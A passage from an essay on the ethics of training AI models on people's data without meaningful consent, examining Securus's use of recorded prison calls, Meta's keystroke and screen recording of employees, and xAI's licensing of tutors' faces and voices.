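Elder told MIT Technology Review that a model trained on a large archive could detect when people are contemplating a crime, "so that you're catching it much earlier in the cycle". Securus says that recording protects prisoners as well as the public, and that it helps police solve and prevent crimes. The claim about protecting prisoners is a serious one, since they are among the likely victims of violence arranged by phone.

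The best examples of monitoring catching serious crimes come from LEO Technologies, a competitor of Securus. ABA Journal's *Prisons and jails use artificial intelligence to monitor inmate phone calls* describes a prisoner who threatened on a call to kill the judge and prosecutor in his case. In Alabama, a prisoner's complaint on the phone led police to a hotel where traffickers were sending a victim. These cases don't show how many innocent conversations the software flags for each crime it catches. Nobody outside Securus can easily work out this rate for its model while the pilot sites remain secret.

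The technology is also lucrative. LEO's price was roughly $500,000 to $600,000 a year for a prison with about 1,000 inmates, which is at least $500 per prisoner. In a 2026 press release, Securus Technologies promoted its platform to investors as well as prison agencies and described technology that "compounds in value". Companies may reasonably charge for security, but the recordings now have value to Securus beyond their value to the prison where the calls took place.

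### Why prisoners have their own research rules

Before 1940, American prisoners seldom took part in medical research that offered them no benefit. Many then volunteered for wartime studies of infectious disease, and drug companies came to rely on prisons for phase 1 trials, which test the toxicity of new drugs on healthy people. By the 1970s this practice was controversial, and the commission that later wrote the Belmont Report investigated it.

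The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects published *Research Involving Prisoners* in 1976. Nearly all the prisoners then taking part in research considered their participation voluntary and wanted the research to continue, but the commission decided that their living conditions "compromise their freedom" and that respecting prisoners meant protecting them from exploitation.

The surgical patient is a possible objection to that conclusion, since his desperate situation doesn't invalidate his consent. But the commission also argued from justice, and that argument works even if every prisoner's consent is valid. Researchers could use prisoners for studies that better-placed people would refuse. The commission thought this unfair even when the risks were small, and held that the convenience or availability of prisoners did not by itself justify choosing them. This applies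 to recorded calls because an archive that a company already owns is a very convenient source of speech.

The government adopted special rules in 1978, as subpart C of the federal research regulations. According to the text that OHRP publishes, research may involve prisoners only if it falls into one of these categories, apart from a narrow waiver for epidemiology and some exempt research:

- studies of incarceration and criminal behaviour, with minimal risk and no more than inconvenience to the subjects;
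- studies of prisons as institutions or of prisoners as incarcerated people, with the same limits;
- research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners as a class, such as hepatitis or drug addiction, after the government has consulted experts and published a notice;
- research on practices that are reasonably likely to improve the subject's own health or well-being.

At least one member of the review board must be a prisoner or a suitable prisoner representative, and most of the other members must have no connection with the prison. The board must check that the advantages of taking part are not so great, compared with ordinary prison food, medical care and earnings, that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. The risks must be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept. The review board must also have adequate assurance that parole boards will ignore participation,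 and researchers must tell each prisoner this in advance.

### Would a review board have approved it?

Securus did not need approval under these rules, because subpart C applies only to research that HHS conducts or supports. An Institute of Medicine panel criticised this sort of gap and wanted the same regulations to cover all prison research. Wendy Visscher, a member of the panel, said in Relias Media's *IOM panel recommends changes to review of prisoner research* that the review that prisoners got depended on the prison system, the research institution and the source of funding.

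Even if the Common Rule covered all research, it might not have applied to the Securus models. According to Campbell University's *Guidance Projects Not Meeting the Definition of Research* (2018), the rule does not count information gathering by or for a criminal justice agency as research if the agency has legal authority for it and it is "solely for criminal justice or criminal investigative purposes". Monitoring Texas prisoners for the Texas prison system fits that description. Developing a product for other customers fits less well because of the word "solely", but Securus could still argue that it was building software, not doing research to produce generalizable knowledge.

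Suppose instead that HHS had paid a university to build the same model as a research project. The category most likely to fit would be the study of criminal behaviour. Training on old recordings might qualify if the university kept them secure and did not report anyone. Testing the model on live calls would be much harder to defend, because a flagged call could lead to punishment, which is more than an inconvenience.

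Many people in a seven-year archive will have left prison and gain nothing from safer cell blocks, which weakens another argument the university might make, that the model improves prisoners' well-being by preventing violence. The commission also told boards to be particularly cautious about research whose main purpose is to enforce conformity with norms set by prison officials, and said that such conformity "cannot be assumed to improve" a prisoner's condition.

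The other safeguards fit this case poorly. The rule on inducements covers pay and comforts that are too attractive, but Securus offered nothing for the data. The parole rule covers a prisoner's participation in the study, but not what the finished model might later output about the prisoner, which could matter far more to a parole board. The comparison with outside volunteers is more useful. I doubt many people would let their phone company train a commercial product on seven years of their family calls for no payment.

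The university would have a better case for waiving consent than the company that collected student essays, because finding everyone on the old calls might be impracticable. That argument would not apply to future calls, because the recorded message that both people already hear could include a request for consent. A board would probably have rejected the project as Securus ran it. It might have approved a version that used new calls, asked both people for consent, hid their answers from prison staff and did not report anyone.

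A drawback of a consent-based version of the model is that people planning crimes would be the least likely to agree. The developer could partly make up for this by using calls that investigators had already linked to crimes. The security argument for using those calls without consent is much stronger than for using everyone's conversations.

### Does a right to monitor include a right to train?

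Securus's strongest defence is that it never needed consent. Prisons lawfully monitor calls, and asking a prisoner's permission to listen for an escape plan would be absurd. A prisoner has no right to an unmonitored call with a friend, so on O'Neil's account the prisoner has nothing to waive.

Defenders of the training could also argue that software should be treated like an experienced officer who has learned how smugglers talk by listening to thousands of calls. Nobody thinks the officer needs the callers' consent to use that knowledge, and the officer may even take it to a job at another prison.

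I think this defence mostly succeeds when a prison system controls the model and uses it only on its own calls. The training serves the purpose that justified the recording, and the prison could have used the same recordings to train its staff. The prison would still have to show that the model works well enough to be worth the intrusion.

The defence is weaker for a product that Securus owns and sells, because the authority to monitor belongs to the prison and Securus records on its behalf. A prison may read prisoners' letters to check for contraband, but that doesn't give the prison, or a contractor that opens the mail, the right to publish them as a book. Training may be a lesser wrong than publication because it usually doesn't expose what prisoners said in the same way, but both go beyond the purpose that justified monitoring without consent.

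A contract for phone service does not amount to a public decision that Texas calls should help protect prisons elsewhere. If a public body had made that decision and set limits on what Securus could keep and earn, the company would have a good defense in pointing out that its other customers are prisons too, and that police agencies share intelligence without consulting the people it concerns. The prison's authority over someone's calls also ends at release, while the model may go on using what it learned from them for as long as the company sells it.

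### Who pays for the monitoring

Tylek also complains that Securus was "actually charging them while collecting their data". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which caps the price of prison calls, has since made it easier to charge callers for surveillance. In 2024, it chose the caps from a range whose lower end excluded five of the seven categories of security cost, including recording, monitoring and voice identification. The FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communication Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025) put those five back, so the caps now reflect all seven, for which companies had reported total costs of $569.9 million. The cap on audio calls from prisons rose from 6 to 11 cents a minute, and companies may add up to 2 cents for the facility's costs. They had to comply from April 6, 2026.

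The FCC reasoned that without higher rate caps, some jails would give up security tools or stop offering calls. Prison Policy Initiative's *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps* replied that neither the companies nor the FCC had published data to support this. Prison Phone Justice found that 94 percent of prisons had rates below the new caps.

The new caps do not include the cost of the Securus models, because they are based on cost data from 2022, before the company started building them. But the FCC plans to collect new data before it sets permanent rates, and it acknowledges in its order that reported security costs can include research and the development of companies' own software. Under those rates, callers could end up paying for models trained on their conversations. UCC Media Justice, which is challenging the 2025 order in court, expects oral argument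 in 2027.

Charging people for calls makes the exchange less fair, though it doesn't make their consent less valid. The 1976 commission considered how to pay prisoners without exploiting them or tempting them too strongly. One suggestion was that sponsors pay the same rate as outside prison, with the prisoner receiving an ordinary prison wage and the rest going into a fund for all inmates. Securus could do something similar by lowering everyone's call rates. Giving free minutes only to prisoners who agreed to training would put the most pressure on those who could least afford to call home.

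### The people who answer

Relatives are not prisoners, so subpart C gives them no extra protection. A mother who answers her son's call hears the recording notice and may hang up. A prison can reasonably make recording a condition of talking to an inmate, much as it searches visitors, but she has committed no crime and the prison has no general authority over her. If the developer needs consent to train on the call, it needs hers as well as her son's, because he cannot consent for her. She too would lose contact with someone she loves by refusing.

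In 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked vendors about software that would identify both detainees and the people they call by their voices (Kimery, 2026, *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*). The agency wants to build voice profiles from calls already in its archives. It told one potential contractor that it had not specified how long it would keep them (Manríquez, 2026, *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees (SCOOP)*). This was a request for information, so ICE may never buy the system. But a relative who accepted the recording of one call years ago had no reason to expect that the government might later use it to recognise her voice.

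Prisons generally have no right to listen to lawyers' confidential calls with clients. New York City's jails keep a list of more than 300,000 numbers that Securus is not supposed to record, but the list protects only the numbers that somebody has added. A coalition including the privacy group EPIC said that AI surveillance in New York prisons and jails had illegally recorded and transcribed calls between lawyers and clients. The Legal Aid Society argues in *LAS Suit* that the state's surveillance of calls to its legal helpline prevents prisoners from speaking honestly with their attorneys.

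Security cannot justify training on calls that the prison had no right to monitor, such as those between prisoners and their lawyers. Deleting a recording afterwards would not reliably remove its influence from the model, so Securus would have to screen out such calls before training. The lawyer's permission would not be enough, because the confidentiality exists to protect the prisoner.

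## Meta's recording of its employees' computer use

In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional snapshots of their screens. Meta called the program the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) and wanted to use the recordings to train AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. When an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." The exchange appears in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

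Meta told its staff about the recording but never asked them to agree to it, so the question of whether they were coerced into agreeing doesn't arise. Meta's best defence is that it didn't need their agreement, because anyone who takes a job already accepts that the employer will use what they do at work.

### Why Meta wanted its own staff

According to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, an internal memo said that Meta's models struggled with basic actions such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. It said staff could help "simply by doing their daily work". The technical reason is plausible because artificial data doesn't capture the unpredictable ways people respond when, say, a window moves, as Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineers' association IEEE, points out in TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes*.

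Meta needed to record people doing office tasks, but it could have paid outsiders to do them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told staff on 30 April that models learn from watching "really smart people do things". Common Dreams reported that he expected Meta's thousands of strong engineers to improve its models' coding faster than rivals without such a workforce could. This is a reason to prefer employees, but it doesn't justify denying them a choice.

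The timing made many employees suspicious. Bosworth had just described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

### From petition to suspension

On 12 May, employees in at least five US offices posted flyers against the program (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*). On the flyers, they called MCI an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asked staff to sign a petition (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs*). In the copy that zeroonetwothree posted as *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, the signatories demanded that Meta not collect computer-use data for AI training. They also complained that nobody had shown them a completed privacy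 review, although Bosworth had told employees that the project had passed one of "the usual kind".

At the end of May, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported that MCI was more extensive than Meta had first described and collected data from more than 200 apps and websites. Internal documents listed email contents, chat messages, browsing history and code changes among the data it might capture, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*.

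By June the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. Employees had also complained that the software drained their laptop batteries and used up their home internet allowance. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, announced that staff could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request a full exemption.

On 18 June, Meta discovered that anyone in the company could open databases of MCI recordings. Kasriel said the company had dealt with the problem within four hours, but eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* notes that the first fix failed. Meta suspended MCI on 22 June. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations and performance data, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). HR Brew reports that it also included one employee's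 tax and medical records. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it.

In mid-September the program was still suspended. Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if MCI resumed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition. Meta had not explained how it had used the recordings or whether it had trained any model on them.

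### The promise about other uses

Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone promised that the company would use MCI data only to train models, not for performance assessments. According to DIGIT, Zuckerberg told staff that no humans were reviewing the data and that "content is sort of stripped out as much as is possible".

Employees had good reason to care about this promise, because a log of someone's keystrokes also shows how fast she types and when she stops. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that companies have historically used such software to look for misconduct and non-work activity.

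Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company in July 2026, alleging that it used AI systems and keystroke monitoring to target people on medical or parental leave for layoffs (Mion, 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). It is unclear whether the suit concerns MCI. Employers monitored keystrokes long before anyone wanted them for AI training, so it may concern a different tool.

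If the allegation is true and concerns MCI, Meta broke its promise. If it is true but concerns another tool, Meta may have kept its promise about MCI, but that promise protected employees less than it appeared to, because the company could get similar information another way.

The June exposure weakens the promise whatever happens in court, because a manager could have checked someone's performance in the open databases even if company policy forbade it. Futurism reported that Bosworth admitted the program's implementation had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review. Employees therefore got less protection than was described in the review he had cited to reassure them.

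### Does the job already include this?

Meta pays its employees for their work, supplies the laptops and ordinarily owns the code and documents they produce. An employer can also ask an experienced engineer to let a trainee watch her work. Few people would say that the trainee needs the engineer's consent, just as few would say that the prison officer needs consent to learn from the calls he listens to. On this view, a model that learns from employees' work is no different from the trainee.

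American law gives employees little basis for objecting to the recording. Ajunwa said there is no federal limit on worker surveillance, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers in broad terms that they are being monitored. That doesn't settle whether the recording was ethical, but Meta can at least say it didn't take anything its employees had a legal right to withhold.

Some workers accept the argument too. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, interviewed 20 designers, writers and programmers, 12 of them company employees and eight freelancers. Almost all wanted companies to ask before training AI on their work. The few who thought consent unnecessary were employees, who reasoned that the company owned what they made during working hours. One software engineer said of her employer, "they own it and it's their code".

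Another engineer also said his company could do whatever it wanted with the code, but concluded that "we can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". That sounds more like resignation than agreement. Kyi and colleagues conclude that the freedom to refuse may exist only in theory when work is scarce. An employer that hears no objections can't tell whether its staff agree or think objecting is pointless.

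The sample was small and young, with an average age under 29, and the researchers found participants through personal contacts and a freelancing website. They also asked about finished work, whereas MCI recorded how people produced the work, including every sentence they deleted. Someone who commissions a portrait owns the painting, but that doesn't give them the right to film the painter's hands and use the film to teach a machine to paint.

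Meta's authority to assign tasks therefore gives it a stronger argument than its ownership of the results. An employer can change what a job involves within reason, and helping to train a model is a fairly natural task for an engineer at an AI company, though less so for a recruiter or an accountant. But if Meta had told either of them to spend an hour a week demonstrating how to use a spreadsheet, it would be hard to call that a violation of their rights. Meta has a respectable case that it didn't need separate consent to record ordinary work in work applications.

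### Private content and other people's messages

That case doesn't cover everything on a work laptop. Meta allowed MCI to observe employees on Gmail, and Bosworth advised anyone with concerns that "it may be best not to check personal email on your work computer". This is fair advice about holiday plans but less helpful for the private paperwork that comes with having a job, such as health insurance claims or an employer-sponsored visa application. Employees worried that MCI would capture passwords, credit card details and immigration documents, none of which Meta can claim under its right to direct their work.

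Recording other people's messages is even harder to justify. A friend who wrote to an employee's Gmail account has no contract with Meta, and neither does a customer whose details the employee opened while fixing a problem. Even if every employee had eagerly agreed, they could not have consented for these people, just as a prisoner can't consent for the mother who answers his call.

Meta told its employees outside the United States that the tool was running on the computers of American colleagues they might email or chat with, according to Engadget's *Meta's employee mouse tracking program could reportedly violate EU privacy laws*. The notice gave employees abroad no real choice, because they could hardly stop writing to their colleagues.

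Stone described the data as "things like mouse movements, clicking buttons, and navigating dropdown menus", which suggests that Meta could have left out the contents of messages. An agent probably does need to see the screen to learn what people are responding to when they click, but the screen could show a practice inbox of invented emails. Recording people in practice accounts would lose some realism but avoid most of the harm to outsiders.

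### Training a possible replacement

Many employees objected to the training's purpose as well as the privacy risk. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* describes them as "training the very systems built to replace them".

This is unpleasant, but it doesn't obviously violate anyone's rights. Employers often ask departing workers to train their successors, and programmers spend much of their time automating tasks that people used to do by hand. No company owes its staff permanent jobs. Anyone who thinks MCI wronged employees by threatening their jobs would have to explain why ordinary automation doesn't also wrong workers.

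The complaint is more persuasive as a complaint about unfair terms. An employee whom Meta recorded in late April and laid off in May got her normal salary for those weeks, while the company may benefit from the recordings for years. Many of the employees Kyi and colleagues interviewed thought their salary was adequate payment for AI training while they were employed, but wanted more if their employer used their work after they left. One programmer was fairly relaxed about training because current tools weren't very powerful, but would be much more reluctant if a model could learn enough from his code to threaten his job prospects elsewhere.

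An engineer who trains another person gains one more competitor for her next job, but a model trained on recordings of her work can compete with her at every company that buys it. Nobody was negotiating over that possibility when most of Meta's staff signed their contracts, so their salaries probably didn't include compensation for it. Meta could have answered this complaint by paying a bonus for the recordings or by giving more severance pay to the people it had recorded and then dismissed.

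Other companies already pay for similar data. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, notes that OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs, with confidential material removed. Those files may belong to a former employer, which is a separate problem, but the contractors at least knew they were supplying training data and could turn the work down.

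### What the pause and the exemption allowed

Before June, an employee who didn't want Meta to record her work had to resign or break the rules. An engineer with another offer could resign without much hardship, while one on a sponsored visa might have to leave the country.

The 30-minute pause partly addressed the privacy problem. An employee could switch off the recording while she filled in a medical form, if she remembered to and knew in advance that something private was about to appear. The pause did not protect colleagues whose messages arrived while the tool was running.

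The pause was much less useful to an employee who objected to training the model at all. If Meta had placed no limit on how often people could use it, she could have avoided being recorded for an eight-hour day only by pressing the button sixteen times. A company that meant to let people refuse would not record them by default and give them a control suited only to withholding particular moments.

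Meta decided who could get an exemption, which limited its use as a way to refuse. People Matters' *Meta adds 30-minute pause option to employee tracking programme after backlash* reports that exemptions were for remote workers with limited bandwidth, people handling sensitive material and anyone who met other approved criteria. An engineer whose only reason was that she didn't want to train a possible replacement did not clearly qualify. She could still apply, but she would have to reveal her objection to a company that had laid off thousands of people the month before. Meta may not have intended to hold the objection against her, but she couldn't have known that.

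### Why Meta left its European staff out

Meta never installed MCI on its European employees' computers. According to Platformer, this is because European privacy law and worker protections rule out such invasive tracking. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that the practice would probably violate the GDPR. He added that German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime, and that Italy forbids electronic monitoring of productivity.

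Asking European staff for consent would probably not have solved this, because the European Data Protection Board accepts employees' consent only in exceptional cases. In its guidelines, for example, the Board doubts that staff asked to agree to camera monitoring at work could respond without feeling pressure to say yes. An employer can create that pressure without threatening anyone, because it controls their pay and prospects. Consent is also impractical for most employers, who can't run a payroll, for example, on permission that staff may withdraw at any time.

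Employers in Europe therefore usually rely on other legal grounds. They can process bank details because they need them to perform the employment contract, and report salaries to the tax office because the law obliges them to. For things like network security, they can often claim a legitimate interest.

The first two grounds fit MCI badly. No law obliges Meta to train agents, and it can employ an engineer without recording her keystrokes. Legitimate interests is the most promising ground, since building a better product is a legitimate aim. But Meta would have to show that the recording was necessary for that aim, which would be hard if paid volunteers could supply similar data. The private messages and the power imbalance would also weigh against Meta.

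Some European employees' data still reached the system because American employees exchange messages with them. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta presented this as accidental overflow. It was predictable in a global company, though it may not have been intended. A legal expert told Reuters that even limited capture of European employees' data could break the GDPR.

The exclusion of European employees also weakens Meta's argument that the recording was simply part of the job. Those employees kept working without MCI, so Meta could evidently employ people without recording them when it had a legal reason to.

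### What an optional program would need

If MCI returns on a voluntary basis, Meta's employees will have to judge whether it is safe to say no. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023) studied a situation much like this one, in six sessions of about 90 minutes with 15 participants from ten organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India. One session had only one participant, after the others rescheduled or dropped out.

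The researchers asked participants to imagine that their employer had introduced Amellio, an invented app that passively collects data through a work device and a wearable sensor and tells workers about their wellbeing. Nobody has to use Amellio, but managers encourage it. The researchers based the discussion on Planned Parenthood's standard that consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. They then showed participants three sketches of possible improvements: a more detailed consent screen, a conversation with a manager and one of the app's developers, and a government policy on employee health data.

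Although the app was optional, several participants thought that workers might feel coerced into using it. Some feared disappointing a manager or damaging the relationship. One felt that even the improved consent screen assumed she would say yes. The conversation with a manager was meant to let workers negotiate, but a participant with experience as a union organiser compared it to outing yourself as someone with concerns. Another, who is autistic, had concerns he would never raise with his manager because they could reveal his diagnosis.

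One software developer disagreed, and thought a request was a problem only if the employer singled someone out. MCI would be acceptable by that standard, since Meta imposed it on its US staff in general. But a request to everyone can still put pressure on the few who refuse, especially if their manager can see who they are.

The participants suggested several remedies that Meta could adopt:

- The program should be off until someone chooses to join, and refusing should bring no penalty or different treatment.
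- Managers should not know who has signed up.
- Workers should have time to think, and should be able to review the decision later.
- Workers should be able to discuss the terms as a group, with help from someone who represents only their interests.
- An outside body should check that the employer keeps its commitments.

One participant wanted to be treated "like a shareholder" if he gave up his chat logs to improve a product. Such a return would make more sense for MCI than for a wellbeing app, because Meta's employees would get nothing else from the recording.

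Chowdhary and colleagues' study can't show how common these worries are. The sample was tiny, the app was imaginary, and many participants were researchers or designers who had probably thought about privacy more than most people. Their worries also differed from those of Meta's employees, since Amellio would collect health data. But the study gives specific reasons why a worker might accept an optional program she dislikes, and an employer could remove some of them at little expense, for example by hiding the list of volunteers from managers.

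Making consent reversible is harder, because deleting someone's recordings doesn't undo training that has already used them. A fixed delay between recording and training would give people time to change their minds and have their recordings deleted before they were used.

Taivo Pungas, chief technology officer of the software company Pactum, told TechTarget that an opt-in program with informed consent would be ideal, but that the choice of who joins could bias the data. This would be a real problem if, say, all the lawyers refused and the model never learned how lawyers work. But dropdown menus work the same way for everyone, and Meta could pay more to recruit people from the groups it was missing.

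Even if MCI were entirely voluntary, it would capture messages from people who hadn't volunteered. To avoid this, Meta would have to keep it out of email and chat, or record volunteers only in practice accounts.

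## xAI's request for its employees' faces and voices

Unlike Meta, Elon Musk's AI company xAI asked its employees for permission to record them. In April 2025 it was developing animated avatars for its chatbot, Grok, and wanted recordings of its staff to train the avatars on how people look and sound in conversation. That July, Business Insider reported that more than 200 employees had recorded their faces and conversations for the project, called Skippy.

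Most of the staff involved were AI tutors, who usually write, label and grade examples for Grok. xAI asked them to sign a form granting it "a perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free license" to use their likeness. xAI could then use a tutor's face and voice anywhere, forever, without paying royalties, and could let other companies use them too.

### What tutors stood to lose

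According to Business Insider, the request made workers uneasy and some refused. Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data* summarises a harsher account that The Wall Street Journal published in November 2025. In that account, xAI asked tutors to sign the form before a staff meeting where a company lawyer explained the project, and nobody at the meeting told them whether they could decline. According to The Hans India's *Elon Musk’s xAI Faces Backlash Over Biometric Data Use*, one employee asked the project leader to "let us know if there's some option to opt out". The leader told staff with concerns to try the contacts listed on a slide. MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion* says the leader gave this answer to several employees who wanted to withdraw their consent.

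A week later, xAI told the tutors in writing that they would "actively participate in gathering or providing data", including audio and video recordings, and that this was "a job requirement". When Gizmodo asked about the Journal's report, an xAI spokesperson replied "Legacy Media Lies" and didn't identify any error.

Both accounts can be true, because some tutors may have refused before the notice went out, or xAI may never have enforced it. xAI had more than 900 tutors that February, according to *Elon Musk's xAI Is Reportedly Set to Hire Thousands of 'AI Tutors'* (Davis, 2025). Most of them therefore apparently did the job without joining Skippy, although xAI may not have asked them all. It is also unclear whether a tutor could have met the requirement by recording for another project without licensing her likeness.

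The Journal's reporting shows that xAI called recording a job requirement after its project leader had avoided a direct question about opting out, but not that xAI dismissed or punished anyone for refusing. Many of the headlines and machine-written summaries in the OECD's *xAI Compels Employees to Surrender Biometric Data for Flirtatious AI Chatbot* use the word "forced", which goes further than the evidence.

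A penalty might also have been hard to detect. Most tutor jobs were temporary and lasted about six months, though they could be extended. A manager who resented a refusal could have let the contract run out, and the tutor would not have known why.

### Threats and alternatives

Before the notice, xAI had made a request without stating any penalty. But OHRP counts implicit threats as coercion, and a project leader who won't say whether staff can opt out gives them reason to fear that they can't. The leader may not have meant to threaten anyone and may not have known the answer. xAI could still have found out and told staff before collecting any signatures.

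The notice made the tutors' situation much more like that of the call centre worker who must sign a release or lose her job. Under Wertheimer and Miller's test, the threat invalidates a tutor's consent if she was entitled to keep her job without licensing her likeness and had no reasonable alternative to signing. If a tutor had signed a week earlier, the notice can't have caused her to sign, but it may explain why she kept recording or stopped asking how to withdraw.

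The jobs paid $35 to $65 an hour, or $1,400 to $2,600 for a 40-hour week, and full-time posts included medical insurance. The refusals Business Insider reported show that some people could afford to risk losing this pay and insurance, but not that everyone could.

xAI later made a different request that was plainly an offer. In the spring of 2026 it promised employees $420 each for their personal tax returns, also to train Grok, according to press reports collected in OECD's *xAI Delays Payment for Employee Tax Data Used in Grok AI Training* (2026). As far as those reports show, an employee who ignored the offer lost only the chance of $420. Two months later xAI still hadn't paid, which broke its promise but didn't turn the offer into a threat. xAI could have recruited volunteers for Skippy in the same way, preferably paying them on time.

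### What the licence allowed

The company lawyer told tutors that xAI was developing avatars for Grok users to talk to, so they knew roughly what the recordings were for, but they may not have known what kind of avatars xAI would make. In July xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion that the company described in its instructions as "codependent" and "always a little horny". Gizmodo reports that some employees who had provided recordings disliked how sexualised the character was.

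A tutor might be willing to help make a cartoon character's mouth move convincingly but object to helping make a sexual companion. If xAI was already planning such a companion in April and didn't tell her, her agreement to "avatars" doesn't clearly cover it. If xAI planned it later, it could have asked her again. Her complaint would mainly be about what she had helped to make, because none of these reports shows that Ani has any tutor's recognisable face or voice.

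The licence covered much more than Ani. One employee asked whether someone could later sell or reuse their likeness without consent, and this appears possible because the licence was sub-licensable. Others feared that their recordings would end up in deepfakes. An agreement can be broad and still valid, and American research rules let people consent in advance to future studies that nobody has yet designed. But the person has to understand how much she is agreeing to and be able to refuse, and xAI's staff could not get a clear answer about refusing.

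The licence also lasts far longer than the job. A tutor will need her face and voice for the rest of her life, unlike her typed answers, which may influence Grok long after she leaves but which she will rarely need again. She also can't predict who will hold the licence. Grok now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. A tutor who signed a form for a private AI company may have licensed her likeness to a very different business.

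### Why a face is different from a typed answer

xAI has a good reply to much of this. It hired tutors to produce training data, so asking them to record a conversation is much less surprising than asking an accountant. If xAI may use a tutor's typed answers forever without paying her again, she needs to explain why her face is different.

Her explanation depends on distinguishing three kinds of data that an employer can get from a worker:

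- Data that is the job, such as the answers and ratings that a tutor produces because xAI pays for them.
- Data that the job throws off, such as the keystrokes that Meta recorded while its employees were doing something else.
- Data about the worker's body, such as her face and voice, which she had before she took the job and keeps when she leaves.

An employer has the strongest claim to data that employees are paid to produce. Data generated as a by-product of their work is harder to classify. In August 2026 Musk told SpaceX employees that Grok would train on the "sum total" of the company's information, including their work. Hong (2026), in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*, notes that SpaceX had not publicly detailed which employee data this covers. Under the "work for hire" rule in American copyright law, employers usually own what their staff create as part of the job. But Cullen, Li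 and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, point out that the rule was meant for things like reports and designs, not for recordings of how people work.

A single recording can belong to more than one of these categories. When a voice actor records training data, her voice is both her work and data about her body, and few people think it's wrong for her to sell it. So the tutor can't argue that such data should never be sold. Her better argument is that a general duty to provide data doesn't include a licence to her likeness, because a likeness can be used against her outside work in ways that typed answers usually can't. Someone could use it to pick her out of a crowd or to make a video in which she appears to say something she never said.

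xAI's own paperwork supports her. In one version of its advertisement for tutors, xAI's *AI Tutor (Full-Time)*, the company required them to acknowledge that "all work is done for hire and owned by xAI". If that had covered their faces and voices, xAI would have had no need of a separate licence. Some laws also treat faces separately. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect scans of people's faces, and an Illinois resident sued over Grok's alleged failure to do so in MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026). That lawsuit concerns users, not employees. A rule requiring written consent wouldn't have helped the tutors much anyway, since a form was exactly what xAI gave them.

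The tutor's argument is weaker if xAI uses the recordings only to teach a model how faces move in general. If nobody can recognise her in the result, her recording is not very different from her typed answers, and xAI can reasonably treat recording as part of a tutor's work. xAI could have used one form for this training and a second, optional form for showing or imitating a particular person. Instead, it combined both uses in one licence and so asked for much more than the training seems to have needed.

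### When the requirement came after hiring

In an early version of the same advertisement, *AI Tutor (Full-Time)*, xAI described the job as labelling data and didn't mention recording. Li quoted almost the same description in autumn 2024 in *Elon Musk's xAI is on a hiring spree for 'AI tutors'*. In the later version, xAI called recording "a fundamental part of the role" and used the same wording as in its notice to the tutors. It is unclear whether xAI changed the advertisement before or after April 2025. Existing tutors had some warning, because by February a few were recording themselves in noisy places to improve Grok's voice commands.

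Someone who reads the later version can choose not to apply, but a tutor who joined under the earlier one may have given up another job for work she thought was typing. She has a better claim than an applicant does that xAI shouldn't make her job depend on recording her face. A six-month contract gives her less to rely on than a long career would, but short contracts also made it easy for xAI to be fair. It could have put the requirement into new contracts and let existing tutors finish on their old terms, delaying the full change by only about six months.

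Early notice also has limits. In the later advertisement, xAI told applicants about recording but not about a perpetual licence, and someone who is comfortable on camera may not want a company to own rights to her face. Notice would also help applicants less if every employer in the industry demanded the same thing, because they could not avoid it by choosing another job there.

### How a performers' union handles the same request

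A tutor who objects alone has to identify herself to the people who decide on her contract, whereas a union can negotiate the terms before anyone asks her to sign. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen and voice performers, has negotiated terms for digital replicas, which are computer-generated imitations of a particular performer's voice or appearance.

Its members approved a new video game agreement in July 2025, with 95 percent in favour, after a strike of nearly a year. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the agreement covers voice acting, motion capture and stunts, and its signatories include Activision and Electronic Arts. Another law firm, Davis+Gilbert, says that, with limited exceptions, a studio needs the performer's consent to make a replica, given in a separate, conspicuous document with a reasonably specific description of the use. A studio may also build a replica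 from existing material that it didn't produce under the agreement, but it must pay the performer a negotiated rate. Particle News adds that studios must pay performers for time spent creating replicas and report to them on how the replicas are used.

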